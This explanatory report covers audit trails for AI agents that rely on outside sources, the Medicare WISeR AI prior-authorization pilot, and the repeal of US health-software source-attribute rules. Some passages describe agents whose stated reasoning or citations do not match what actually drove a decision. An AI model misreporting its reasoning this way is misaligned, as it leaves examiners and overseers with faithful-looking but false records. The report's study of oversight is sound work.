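# Audit trails for AI agent decisions that rely on external knowledge: what to record and how regulated industries test it

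## What an agent's audit trail is, and what outside knowledge adds to it

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses its own steps and calls tools, such as a search engine or a database query, to complete a task. Hospitals, insurers, banks, factories and engineering offices now use agents to make decisions or to prepare them for a person to sign. An audit trail is a protected, time-ordered record that lets an outsider reconstruct how such a decision was made. The outsider is often an examiner, someone on a regulator's or auditor's staff who inspects a firm's records.

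Regulated firms kept audit trails long before language models existed, largely for data they produced themselves. Agents often rely on external knowledge, which is information that an outside party wrote or supplies, such as a clinical guideline, a coverage rule, a credit file, or a technical standard. The audit trail then has to cover that material too, because an examiner will want to know what the source was, who provided it, how well anyone had validated it, and how much it influenced the outcome.

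### How an agent reaches a decision

A person or another program gives the agent a task, and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system in its work, as distinct from its developer) has usually added standing instructions about the agent's role and limits. The model then calls a tool, for example to run a search or open a file. Software around the model runs the call and adds the returned text to the model's context, which is all the text the model works from when it produces its next output. The model reasons over that text, often in writing, and then either calls another tool or takes an action such as sending a message, changing a record or approving an order. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer Anthropic, defines an agent by this cycle, as a language model using tools in a loop.

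An agent chooses what to read while it runs. Anthropic describes agents that hold only file paths, stored queries and web links, and load the contents at run time. Nobody can list in advance which sources a given decision will rely on, so the audit trail has to record them during the run.

The text may not stay in the context for long. Space is limited and models recall less accurately as it fills, so engineers have the system summarise older material or clear the raw results of earlier tool calls. Some designs hand the research to sub-agents, each of which may read tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and often returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. These are sensible ways to improve an agent's work, but an auditor who has only a copy of the context saved at the end of the run can be missing the passage that the decision relied on.

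Memory adds a further complication, because an agent can act in June on a web page it read in March without opening the page again. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists memory among an agent's core components and notes that it can hold information from earlier interactions or external sources.

### An invented example: the replacement gasket

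A chemical plant needs to replace a gasket, the ring that seals the joint between two pipes, but the maker has discontinued the part. A maintenance engineer asks the plant's AI agent whether another maker's part will do. The agent finds the joint's dimensions and pressure rating in a published standard, and the new part's temperature limits in a subscription supplier database. The database has no entry for the solvent that runs through the pipe, so the agent searches the web and reads on a page that the gasket material resists it. The page has no named author, and nobody has reviewed it. The agent approves the part and raises a work order. Five months later the joint leaks, and an examiner asks the plant how it came to approve the gasket.

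The plant has an ordinary log of the prompt, the answer and the time. It records that the engineer asked about the part at 10.42 one Tuesday, and that the agent replied that the part met the standard and suited the solvent. The examiner cannot tell from the log which edition of the standard the agent opened, or what the supplier's database held that morning. The log also omits the web page and any other gaskets the agent looked at and rejected. The statement about the solvent could have come from the web page or from the model's training, and the log does not show which.

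*Brain API* (2026) gives a rough measure of this kind of gap. It tested whether records alone could answer six questions that an auditor might ask after the fact. The log of an admission controller, which accepts or rejects one proposed change at a time, was enough to answer 2.0 of the six on average. The fuller decision record from the paper's own system was enough to answer all six. The ordinary log did not show what the alternatives were, which one the system had chosen, or whether anyone could reproduce the decision. The researchers wrote the questions and built the winning system, so the size of the gap tells us little about other products. They also re-derived ten out of ten decisions from the fuller record, but this confirmed only that the system had taken the top-ranked option that passed its rules. The same check on the gasket would not reveal a wrong temperature limit in the supplier's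 database.

### Log, audit trail, provenance record and explanation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary distinguishes between an audit log and an audit trail. It describes an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities. An *audit trail* must also be sufficient for someone to reconstruct and examine the events that led to a result. A log contains whatever the system recorded, which may not be enough for that reconstruction.

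The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines an audit trail more strictly for drug manufacturing. Its non-binding guidance on good manufacturing practice, *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), describes a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped record. For a run on a laboratory instrument, the trail should include the user, the time, the settings and the details of any reprocessing, and the firm should document why it reprocessed the data. The FDA wrote the definition for the creation, alteration and deletion of electronic records, so it applies to an agent's decisions only by analogy. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) also links technical events to the people who owned, approved or waived something. For agents in critical systems, *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls for one recoverable chain from the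 user's request through the retrieved data, reasoning, tool calls, validation results and human approval to the final action.

How far an outsider can trust an audit trail depends on how well it is protected. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes records that a system merely logs from those that reveal tampering or carry an attestation. The descriptions of the provenance and monitoring systems it compared reported no such protection, and without it a record is only as trustworthy as whoever holds it. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes an open-source research assistant in which the system, not the agent, logs every tool call in an append-only file. According to the paper, if a file later matches its record, that proves only that nothing has changed since the system made the record, not that the entry was true to begin with.

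Provenance is the recorded chain of origins and changes that links a result to what produced it. The standard model for it is *PROV-DM* (2013), published by W3C, the body that sets technical standards for the web. It describes things, the activities that used or produced them, and the people, organisations or software responsible. It also distinguishes between using something and deriving a result from it, which is important for agents. If a painter mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, the painter has used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. W3C concludes that use is necessary for derivation but not sufficient, because the thing used must also influence the result. The standard provides a way to record that influence but does not specify how to establish it.

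An explanation is the reason that a person, or the system itself, gives for a result. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for NIST, distinguishes giving an explanation from giving a correct one, and the accuracy of the explanation from the accuracy of the decision. For example, an agent could correctly approve a gasket but give a false reason for approving it.

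Wang and colleagues grade such evidence by its origin. The software around the model can record directly that the agent opened a page, but someone has to infer afterwards whether the page changed the decision. Wang and colleagues rank the agent's own declarations, such as a citation or a stated line of reasoning, as the weakest evidence, because a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored item it never mentions.

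For the gasket, the four records would give the examiner the following.

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The agent answered "approved" at 10.42 | What the agent read first |
| Audit trail | The order of events: the request, three lookups, the text each returned, the approval | Whether the agent relied on that text, and whether the text was right |
| Provenance record | Where the temperature limit came from and whose hands it passed through | Whether the original test was sound |
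| Explanation | The reasons the agent gave | Whether those reasons produced the approval |

### The four items an examiner needs

The source is the exact item the agent read, identified by document, version and passage. The examiner asks to see the text of that item. In the example, the source is the entry for that part as it stood that morning; "the supplier database" would be too vague. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends recording what entered the model's context rather than everything the agent could have queried.

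The provider is the person or organisation that supplied the source and answers for it. Here the examiner asks who is answerable if the source turns out to be wrong. A standards body answers for the standard, while nobody answers for the web page. The database company answers for its database, although it may only be passing on the gasket maker's own figures.

The validation level covers who checked a source, by what method, for what use and until when. The use is easy to overlook. FDA says of factory software that a firm that validates a computer system in general, but not for its intended use, cannot know whether its workflow runs correctly. Similarly, a committee may have checked the gasket standard thoroughly for dimensions and pressure, but not for use with the solvent. The plant needs to know who checked the standard for the plant's own purpose, and whether that check was still in date.

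Influence is how far the decision would have differed without a given source. The examiner would ask whether the agent would have approved this gasket if it had never found the web page. That can't be read from a log, because the run without the page never took place. Someone has to repeat the decision with the page removed, or estimate the effect in some other way. Influence is also separate from support because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a tool's output can sway a decision without justifying it. A source with a low validation level and a large influence is the main concern, and the web page may well be one.

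### Why outside knowledge is harder to audit than a firm's own data

The examiner's job would be easier if the agent had relied only on the plant's own maintenance records. The plant controls that database, so it can keep old versions and find out which employee or instrument made an entry. FDA expects drug makers to keep data for the whole retention period, along with the details needed to reconstruct the work, such as the time, the operator and the instrument. A manufacturer can do this because it runs the laboratory.

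Outside sources change without notice. W3C gives the example of a daily weather report, whose underlying data differ from day to day, and warns that provenance is hard to state precisely for anything that keeps changing. A web link in an audit trail leads to the current page, which may no longer match what the agent read. The usual remedy is a snapshot, which is a stored copy or cryptographic fingerprint of the source as it was when the agent read it. A fingerprint takes up almost no space and lets an examiner confirm that a copy matches what the agent read, but someone still needs to have kept a copy.

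That somebody may be the provider, who has no duty to the plant's examiner. The plant rents access to the supplier database under a licence that may forbid bulk copying, and the supplier may overwrite old entries on its own schedule. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes a similar difficulty with the models themselves, because no single organisation controls their whole life cycle and a trail has to work across several organisations with partial information.

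External sources vary in quality far more than a firm's own records, most of which follow the same few procedures. An agent's context can contain a committee's standard, text from a commercial database and an anonymous page. Unless the software attaches the provider and validation level to each text when fetching it, the three will look alike in the audit trail.

A search may also return twenty pages when the decision needed only one line, or none. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, if a system did not record the lineage of an action at the time, an auditor can only guess later which retrieved record caused it. This problem can also arise with a firm's own data, but it is much more common with open-ended searches of other people's material.

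### What the 2026 Singapore Consensus asks developers and deployers to log

In May 2026 AI researchers, developers and government institutes met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. The resulting 2026 Singapore Consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on managing the risks of agents sets out ten principles. One is auditability, which requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run.

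Under this principle, agent developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. The traces include how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Users should get an interface for inspecting what the agent did on their behalf. Deployers should adapt the logging to their setting, protect the logs against tampering, and use them for monitoring and incident response. Where several agents work together across organisations, whoever runs the coordination layer should keep the trails coherent. These recommendations are not binding, and the companion report describes its findings as exploratory.

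IMDA is more selective. It advises firms to decide first what they want monitoring to achieve, then to prioritize high-risk activities such as financial transactions and changes to database records, and to make sure nobody can delete the record of a failed run. A plant that followed only the advice on priorities might log the work order in detail but record little about the three lookups, even though the weak point in the gasket decision was a lookup.

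The companion report's guidance on auditability is better on this point, since it covers every tool call and explicitly includes the influence of retrieved information. However, it does not include the provider of that information or its validation level. It also lists influence under reasoning traces, which are largely the agent's own account. Elsewhere, the companion report cites Anthropic research suggesting that such traces do not always match the model's underlying reasoning. The gasket agent could write that it had relied on the standard when the web page had in fact determined its decision, and the plant could log that false statement accurately.

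## Medicare's AI review of treatment requests in six states

Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and for people with disabilities. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot in which private companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments. CMS calls the pilot the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR.

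The external knowledge in these decisions is Medicare's coverage rules, which set out when Medicare pays for a treatment. The rules are public and numbered, and either CMS or one of its regional contractors is responsible for each. In principle, this should make the decisions far easier to audit than the gasket decision, where one source was an anonymous web page. It is unclear whether the software counts as an AI agent. CMS refers broadly to technologies such as AI and machine learning, which could include agents but also much simpler tools, such as a text scanner. An examiner would ask the same questions about the record whether or not the software is an agent.

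### Services, states and vendors

Traditional Medicare has seldom required doctors to ask for approval before treating a patient. Prior authorization, as this is known, is routine in Medicare Advantage, the private plans. WISeR introduces it for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The services include steroid injections into the spine, several kinds of implanted nerve stimulator, fusion of the neck vertebrae and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS chose services it considers vulnerable to fraud and waste, and left out emergency and inpatient-only care.

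Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who for several years had driven two and a half hours each quarter to get a spinal injection. On a trip in February, he learned that he now needed approval first, and he had to come back about a month later.

CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider and Supplier Operational Guide* (2025) links every service to a coverage rule. Eight services have a national coverage determination, which applies across the country. The other five have local coverage determinations from the regional contractors that process Medicare claims. The farmer's injection has three local determinations, and the region determines which one applies.

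CMS assigns one vendor to each state. Genzeon reviews requests in New Jersey, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona. Cohere Health and Humata Health cover Oklahoma and Texas between them.

### From request to decision

A doctor or hospital sends the request and the patient's records either to the vendor or to the regional contractor, which forwards them. The vendor checks that the service, the patient and the sender fall within the pilot, and dismisses the request if they do not. Its software and clinicians then compare the records with the coverage rules. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025), which sets out the vendors' duties, allows the vendor to approve all or part of the request or refuse it. The vendor normally has three days to decide, or two if a delay could endanger the patient. A clinician must review the case before the vendor refuses it on coverage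 grounds, but the guide does not require this for an approval.

After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and can ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the condition. The doctor can also treat the patient anyway, in which case Medicare denies the claim and the doctor can appeal. Doctors can also skip the advance request and bill after treatment, but the regional contractor then holds the bill while the vendor reviews it.

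The guide does not specify what the software does at each step. Innovaccer gave some detail in August, in slides for the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026). It had tuned its AI to find specific information in patients' charts, and it admitted that it could explain its use of AI better. It had also refined its "clinical criteria" after feedback from doctors. This suggests that the software may apply the vendor's own version of the coverage rule, in which case an auditor would need both texts.

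### How the vendors earn their money

Vendors earn a share of the savings when they refuse a request or a claim, and nothing when they approve one. For a refused request, CMS calculates the payment as follows:

payment = B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × q

B is the average amount Medicare spends on the service in that area. The discount, d, is the share of such claims that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, before the pilot. The quality multiplier, q, is 1, 0.95 or 0.90, depending on the vendor's score for measures such as accuracy and timeliness. For a hypothetical service with an average cost of $4,000 and a 10% discount, a vendor with a top score would receive $900 per refusal, and a vendor with the lowest score would receive $810.

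The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot, argues that this rewards vendors for denying care. EFF points out that a poor quality score costs a vendor only 5% to 10% of its payment.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards. A vendor receives at most one payment per patient for a given service, covers the cost of every resubmission, and loses the payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds. CMS also promises to audit decisions regularly against the coverage rules. The threat of losing the payment is a reasonable deterrent, but it works only when a doctor or patient contests a refusal. If neither does, an audit is the main chance of finding a mistake, and the auditor will depend on whatever the vendor recorded.

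The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the pilot in May 2026. According to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026), GAO found that CMS calculates the vendors' pay from requests that did not lead to a paid claim. Medicare's regional contractors instead receive the cost of their reviews. GAO also concluded that the notice launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the vendors, and that CMS should have submitted the notice to Congress before it took effect.

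Senator Ron Wyden placed the GAO decision in the Congressional Record (2026) and proposed a resolution to repeal the WISeR pilot, but in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking it up. A stopgap law now funds the government until 11 December, and opponents could use the next spending bill to halt the pilot.

### What a refusal must state

CMS requires a letter refusing a request to include at least:

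- a tracking number, and instructions for using it on a bill;
- a detailed explanation of the decision;
- notice that the doctor can resubmit without limit, and can ask for a faster review if the patient is at risk;
- instructions for requesting a discussion with a clinician;
- notice that the doctor can treat the patient anyway, receive a denial and appeal.

The list does not expressly require the letter to cite the coverage rule. A vendor could explain that the records do not show that other treatments were tried, without identifying the rule that makes this a condition. In discussions with doctors, reviewers may also consult medical specialty society guidelines if the coverage rule is unclear, and the list does not require the letter to name those either. CMS supplies template letters, approves any that vendors write themselves and can add requirements by written notice, so actual letters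 may contain more than the list requires.

Five months after the launch, CMS's *WISeR Prior Authorization Reason Codes and Statements* (2026) provided standard wording for refusals. One code covers stimulators for the phrenic nerve, which controls the diaphragm. Its statement is that the records do not adequately show that the nerve and diaphragm work, and it cites national rule 160.19. A doctor can use this information to check the decision.

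The wording for spinal fracture repair is vaguer. It refers only to the regional contractor's local coverage determination "and/or" a related article, although the heading above it lists three rule numbers. Neither statement gives the version or date of the rule. Two of the codes for epilepsy patients, WM005 and WM006, have identical text, so a doctor would learn nothing from which one was chosen. The May version of the vendors' guide does not mention the codes or require vendors to use them.

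The date of each decision matters because the requirements have changed. CMS tells vendors to decide requests using the documentation requirements in its operational guide for doctors, and it issued five versions of that guide between October 2025 and March 2026. In February it removed eight billing codes for skin substitutes from the pilot, and in March it changed some of the documentation requirements. A doctor appealing a January refusal could therefore be reading different requirements from those the vendor applied.

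### What vendors must record and report

When a vendor reviews a bill before payment, it must send the regional contractor its conclusion and review log, which CMS says is for record retention and audit. If a decision is appealed, the vendor must also keep and share all relevant documentation that supports the decision. The guide does not define what the log must contain or require a record of what the software recommended before the clinician opened the case.

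Vendors also send quarterly data to CMS, which uses it to calculate their pay and quality scores. In its call for applications, quoted in EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026), CMS said it would measure the number of requests, processing times, approvals and refusals, and the results of resubmissions and appeals. It also mentioned the suitability of vendors' documentation. Most of these measures are totals, which could show that one vendor refuses far more requests than another, but an examiner would need the individual files to find out why.

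### What CMS told four of the vendors

EFF's lawsuit produced about 1,000 pages of records in September 2026 and more than 800 in October. The October release includes letters that CMS sent to four of the six vendors during the pilot's first three months. Hanson summarizes the main allegations and the replies.

| Vendor and state | Date of letter | What CMS alleged | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
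| Genzeon, New Jersey | 6 February | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took full responsibility; had resolved most of the causes |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | 20 February | Its online portal had missed both the original deadline and an extended one; CMS demanded a corrective action plan and threatened to withhold payment | No written reply in the release |
| Zyter, Arizona | 27 February | It had sent no decision letters and might lack adequate processes for complaints | Had joined about a month late; the problems were technical and did not affect clinical review; it was meeting deadlines by 28 February |
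| Virtix Health, Washington | 17 March | Doctors had complained; some decision letters were blank or incomplete; its pattern of denials raised questions | No written reply in the release |

Three of the four letters concern decision letters that were late, missing or incomplete. This matters because doctors and patients learn the reason for a refusal from the decision letter. A doctor who receives a blank letter cannot tell which requirement the patient failed to meet, and has little information to use when resubmitting.

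Only the allegation about Virtix's denials directly challenges the decisions. CMS later required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour deadline. That finding did not concern the accuracy of the company's AI, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

According to EFF, status reports from the same months show that one request went unanswered for 83 days, that two vendors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix refused more than it approved. Innovaccer reported in August that it was approving about 80% of cases and dismissing 22%. These figures total more than 100%, so the 80% must refer to a smaller group, presumably the cases it had decided. Such rates may reflect differences in the requests as well as in how vendors review them, and they cannot show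 whether a vendor read a coverage rule correctly.

### The Texas approval figures

Two approval rates from the Texas pilot offer limited evidence of how often clinicians overrule the software. According to EFF's complaint, officials reported that vendors initially approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after human review. The complaint, which credits *Washington Post* reporting from March 2026, does not name the officials or give the number of requests, and it cites no CMS data for either figure.

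The wording is ambiguous. If 84% is the final approval rate for all requests, clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that had not passed at first, or about 58%. If it is the approval rate for only the requests that clinicians reviewed, they approved about 32 of every 38, and the overall rate was about 94%. The 62% may also be the approval rate at first decision and the 84% the rate after resubmission, in which case some doctors may just have sent in missing records. *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the figures differently again, as a comparison of approvals among requests that the AI had denied.

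The 58% is therefore not an established reversal rate, and even if it were, it would not be the software's error rate. CMS requires a clinician to review a case before a refusal on coverage grounds, so the software may pass unclear cases to a clinician without recommending anything. A high approval rate at that stage would be some evidence that clinicians do more than confirm the software's output, but it would not show whether the remaining 16 refusals were right.

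The complaint also contrasts the Texas figures with an approval rate of more than 92% in Medicare Advantage. CMS picked the WISeR services because it suspected waste, so the comparison supports few conclusions.

### Whether the clinician's review settles the matter

CMS's main answer to its critics is that licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay, using standardised, evidence-based procedures. Virtix Health likewise assures doctors on its *WISeR Model* page that technology alone never declines a request.

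EFF acknowledges the CMS requirement but argues that AI recommendations often influence the people who review them. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) summarises a further concern from October, that reviewers may lack the time or authority to override the software. It also notes that CMS's description of clinician review predates the October records and so does not respond to them. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) calls for stronger legal limits on the government's use of automated decisions.

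CMS and EFF could both be right. A clinician can make the final decision in every case and still be heavily influenced by a summary that the software wrote, especially if the summary leaves out a relevant page of the patient's chart. The clinician's signature identifies who took responsibility for the refusal, but not how much the software influenced it. To measure that influence, CMS would need to know what the software produced, what the clinician read before deciding and how often clinicians disagreed with the software. It could also have other clinicians decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the software's output.

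### What the released records let an outsider check

EFF's list of the released records includes the vendors' contracts, the guide to data reporting, status reports, the CMS letters and applications from 66 companies. It does not include individual decision files, software logs or results of accuracy tests, although EFF asked for any such tests. Patient privacy would be a good reason to withhold most individual files from the public, but a CMS examiner could ask the vendor for them.

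In a case like the Oklahoma farmer's injection, an outsider can easily identify the provider as Novitas, the regional contractor for Oklahoma and Texas, and can use CMS's guides to narrow the source down to a local coverage rule. But the outsider cannot establish which version or passage the vendor applied, or whether a reviewer also consulted another guideline.

The validation level is mixed. The coverage rule is official and was adopted for exactly this kind of decision, so its standing is much clearer than the web page's in the gasket example. But the listed records do not show who checked that a vendor's software applied the rule correctly. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that it would go live with software it had not fully tested.

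The released records do not let an outsider check whether the coverage rule influenced a decision. Innovaccer told CMS that it would automatically approve every request until its software was fully working. For any request approved that way, the rule had no influence on the decision, even if the approval letter looked the same as one that followed a full review.

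## The US rule that made health software name its sources, and its repeal

The records from Medicare's pilot do not show which version of a coverage rule a vendor applied. A US federal rule called HTI-1 addressed part of this problem from January 2025, for advice that clinicians get from health-record software. It required developers to identify the guideline behind a piece of automated advice, or describe how they had built and tested the model that produced it. On 26 October 2026 the government released a second rule, HTI-5, which removes these requirements from 28 December.

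Both rules come from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the federal certification programme for health-record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and doctors need certified software for some Medicare programmes, so most have it. Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* gives the government's figures from when it adopted HTI-1: certified software supported care by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians.

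### What the software had to show

HTI-1 covers tools that advise clinicians while they use the record, and divides them into two kinds. An evidence-based tool applies published research or a guideline, for example by warning that a drug needs a lower dose in patients with weak kidneys. A predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), relies on a model trained on data.

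ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) sets out the facts that the software must make available about each tool, which ONC calls source attributes. An evidence-based tool has 13. Four of them concern the origin of the advice:

- the bibliographic citation of the research or guideline;
- the developer who translated it into software;
- who funded that technical work;
- the release date and any revision date.

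The other nine indicate whether the tool uses particular patient data, such as race, sex or date of birth. The first four are much older than HTI-1. ONC (2023) listed them as existing requirements, and certified software has had to display source attributes or a citation in some form since ONC's 2012 rules.

AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* (2024) lists 31 attributes for predictive tools. They cover the developer, the intended patients and users, known risks, the training data, steps to make the output fair, testing on outside data, performance, and plans for monitoring and updates. A description like this is often called a model card. HTI-1 also required developers to analyse and reduce the risks of the predictive tools they supplied.

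A model card could comply with the rule and still lack important information. For 11 of the 31 attributes, the software only had to indicate when the information was not available. Those 11 include all four attributes on external validation (testing on data from a different source than the training data), as well as performance on outside data, performance on the hospital's own data, and evidence that the tool had improved patients' health. A developer could therefore report how well a sepsis alert worked on data like its training data and give the hospital no evidence that it worked anywhere else.

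The duty to supply descriptions also applied only to tools that came with the developer's own software. If a hospital bought an AI tool from another company, the record software had to provide fields for the attributes, but someone had to find and enter the information.

### How the attributes match an examiner's questions

The attributes cover the source, the provider and the validation level unevenly, and they say little about influence.

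| Item | Evidence-based tool | Predictive tool |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Citation, release date and revision date | Description of the training data |
| Provider | Developer and funder of the software version; the citation should identify the guideline's publisher | Developer's name and contact details; funder |
| Validation level | No attribute | Intended use and patients; who tested the tool on outside data and how; performance; schedule for monitoring and updates |
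| Influence | No attribute | Intended role, such as informing or replacing clinical management |

For an evidence-based tool, the citation and dates identify a document and its version, but not the passage used. The rule sensibly separates the guideline from the developer's translation of it into software, because a developer can turn a sound guideline into a faulty alert. However, no attribute covers who checked the translation. A hospital could learn that a dosing alert came from a respected medical society's guideline, but not whether anyone had tested the alert against it.

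The predictive list is much stronger on validation. It covers almost everything an examiner would want to know: who tested the tool, by what method, for which patients and how often the developer will check it again. It also covers the role the developer intended the tool to play in the decision, but a tool meant only to inform doctors may in practice determine most of their decisions.

### Why a description of the tool cannot reconstruct a decision

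Suppose in March a doctor accepts the dose that an evidence-based tool suggests for a patient with weak kidneys. In April the guideline's publisher lowers the recommended dose, and the developer updates the tool. In June an examiner asks why the patient received too much. The software shows a complete, current description of the tool, as HTI-1 requires, and that description cites the April revision. HTI-1 does not require the software to attach the March description to the patient's case, so the examiner would have to ask the developer which version the doctor used.

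A fixed citation works for the dosing tool, which relies on one guideline, but not for an AI agent that searches for guidance. The agent may open a kidney guideline for one patient and a drug label for the next. HTI-1's predictive list could still describe the agent's training, testing and intended use, but the examiner could not learn from it which document the agent had opened for the patient in March.

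One clause of HTI-1 does concern individual decisions. It requires certified software to let users give feedback on evidence-based tools and let selected staff export that feedback. The export must include at least the tool, the action taken, the user's identity and any comments, the date and the location. According to ONC (2024), the action could be viewing, accepting, declining, ignoring, overriding or modifying the advice.

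This is the closest thing in HTI-1 to an audit trail, and the examiner could learn from it that the doctor accepted the suggested dose. However, the minimum list does not include the patient, the text of the advice or the version of the guideline. The clause also leaves out predictive tools, so a hospital could have a record of how doctors responded to a simple dosing reminder but not of how they responded to a sepsis model.

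### What HTI-5 removes

HTI-5 cuts 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises seven, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. ONC had proposed cutting 34. The criterion for decision-support tools stays, but without the source attributes or the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress on the rule, confirms the effective date of 28 December 2026, with a few amendments following on 1 January.

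The repeal appears to remove the older source attributes for evidence-based tools as well as the model cards for predictive tools, which have drawn most of the debate. HTI-1 put both lists in the same paragraph, (b)(11)(iv). In the Federal Register (2025), ONC proposed removing every source-attribute requirement in that paragraph, along with the next paragraph, which gave users access to the information. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, lists both paragraphs among the final removals, although the article describes the change as the end of predictive model cards. If the whole of (b)(11)(iv) was removed, certified software no longer has to identify the guideline behind its advice.

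The feedback clause seems to have survived the repeal. ONC proposed only to renumber it, and Pennic does not list it among the removals. A hospital may therefore still be able to export a record that a doctor accepted a tool's advice, even though the software does not have to show what the advice was based on.

### ONC's reasons and the objections

In the proposal, ONC argued mainly that hardly anyone used the attributes. Developers had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to read them during care. ONC added that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened or changed one, or that the requirements had led a hospital to remove a poor algorithm.

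That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because software with the new attributes began to reach hospitals at the start of 2025 and ONC published its proposal that December, which left little time to study the effects. Hospitals also had no obvious reason to publish records of who had opened a model card. HTI-1 required access only for a limited set of users, so many of the clinicians ONC had in mind may never have been able to see the cards.

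A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the final rule. Some commenters argued that the real readers of this information are the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software. This answers ONC's point about busy clinicians well. A doctor on a night shift will not read 31 facts about a sepsis alert, but a committee deciding whether to buy the software might, and so might an examiner after a patient is harmed.

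California's attorney general made a similar case in a letter (California Department of Justice, 2026). The office had been asking hospitals since August 2022 how they dealt with racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision tools. Many said they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and hospitals generally knew little about how vendors had built their models. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias.

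The letter also describes a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra care, using past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. To notice a flaw like this, a hospital would need to know what the model predicted and what data it used.

The letter also cites, as evidence of demand, a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important, but the respondents were the coalition's own members, and their ratings don't show that they used model cards. The coalition had also introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems. The evidence from California shows that hospitals lacked information about their tools, but not that HTI-1's cards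 had filled the gap. The attorney general suggested improving the cards if hospitals found them hard to use.

ONC had other reasons for repealing the rule. It had once estimated that transparency could save up to $3 billion over ten years by leading hospitals to choose better sepsis models, but it found no sign of such benefits. It also accepted developers' complaint that the rule applied to certified software but not to many other companies selling similar AI. The complaint is fair, since a hospital could receive a full description of one sepsis alert and nothing about a competing product. The same complaint could equally support a wider rule, but ONC said it lacked the authority to treat all such products alike.

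The proposal also relied on President Trump's order to review AI regulations that might hold back American leadership. California replied that an executive order does not free an agency from justifying its decision. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of the final rule, ONC argued that compliance costs discouraged investment and that algorithm safety was a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools fall outside FDA's review of medical devices.

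The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but this figure covers the whole rule, so it does not show what the source attributes cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of health record software, welcomed several of the changes while still evaluating the rule.

Hospitals can still ask for the same information. Nonalgorithmic advises writing the 31 attributes into purchase contracts and requiring them again with every model update. A large hospital group may have the bargaining power to insist on this, but a small rural hospital may not. An examiner would then find a full description at one hospital and none at another that uses the same tool.

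### What a hospital's access log captures

Separately, the security rule under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. The rule does not prescribe fields, but a typical log entry gives the user, the patient, the time and the action, such as viewing, changing or printing a record. These logs work well for detecting improper access, such as an employee opening a neighbour's file without a medical reason.

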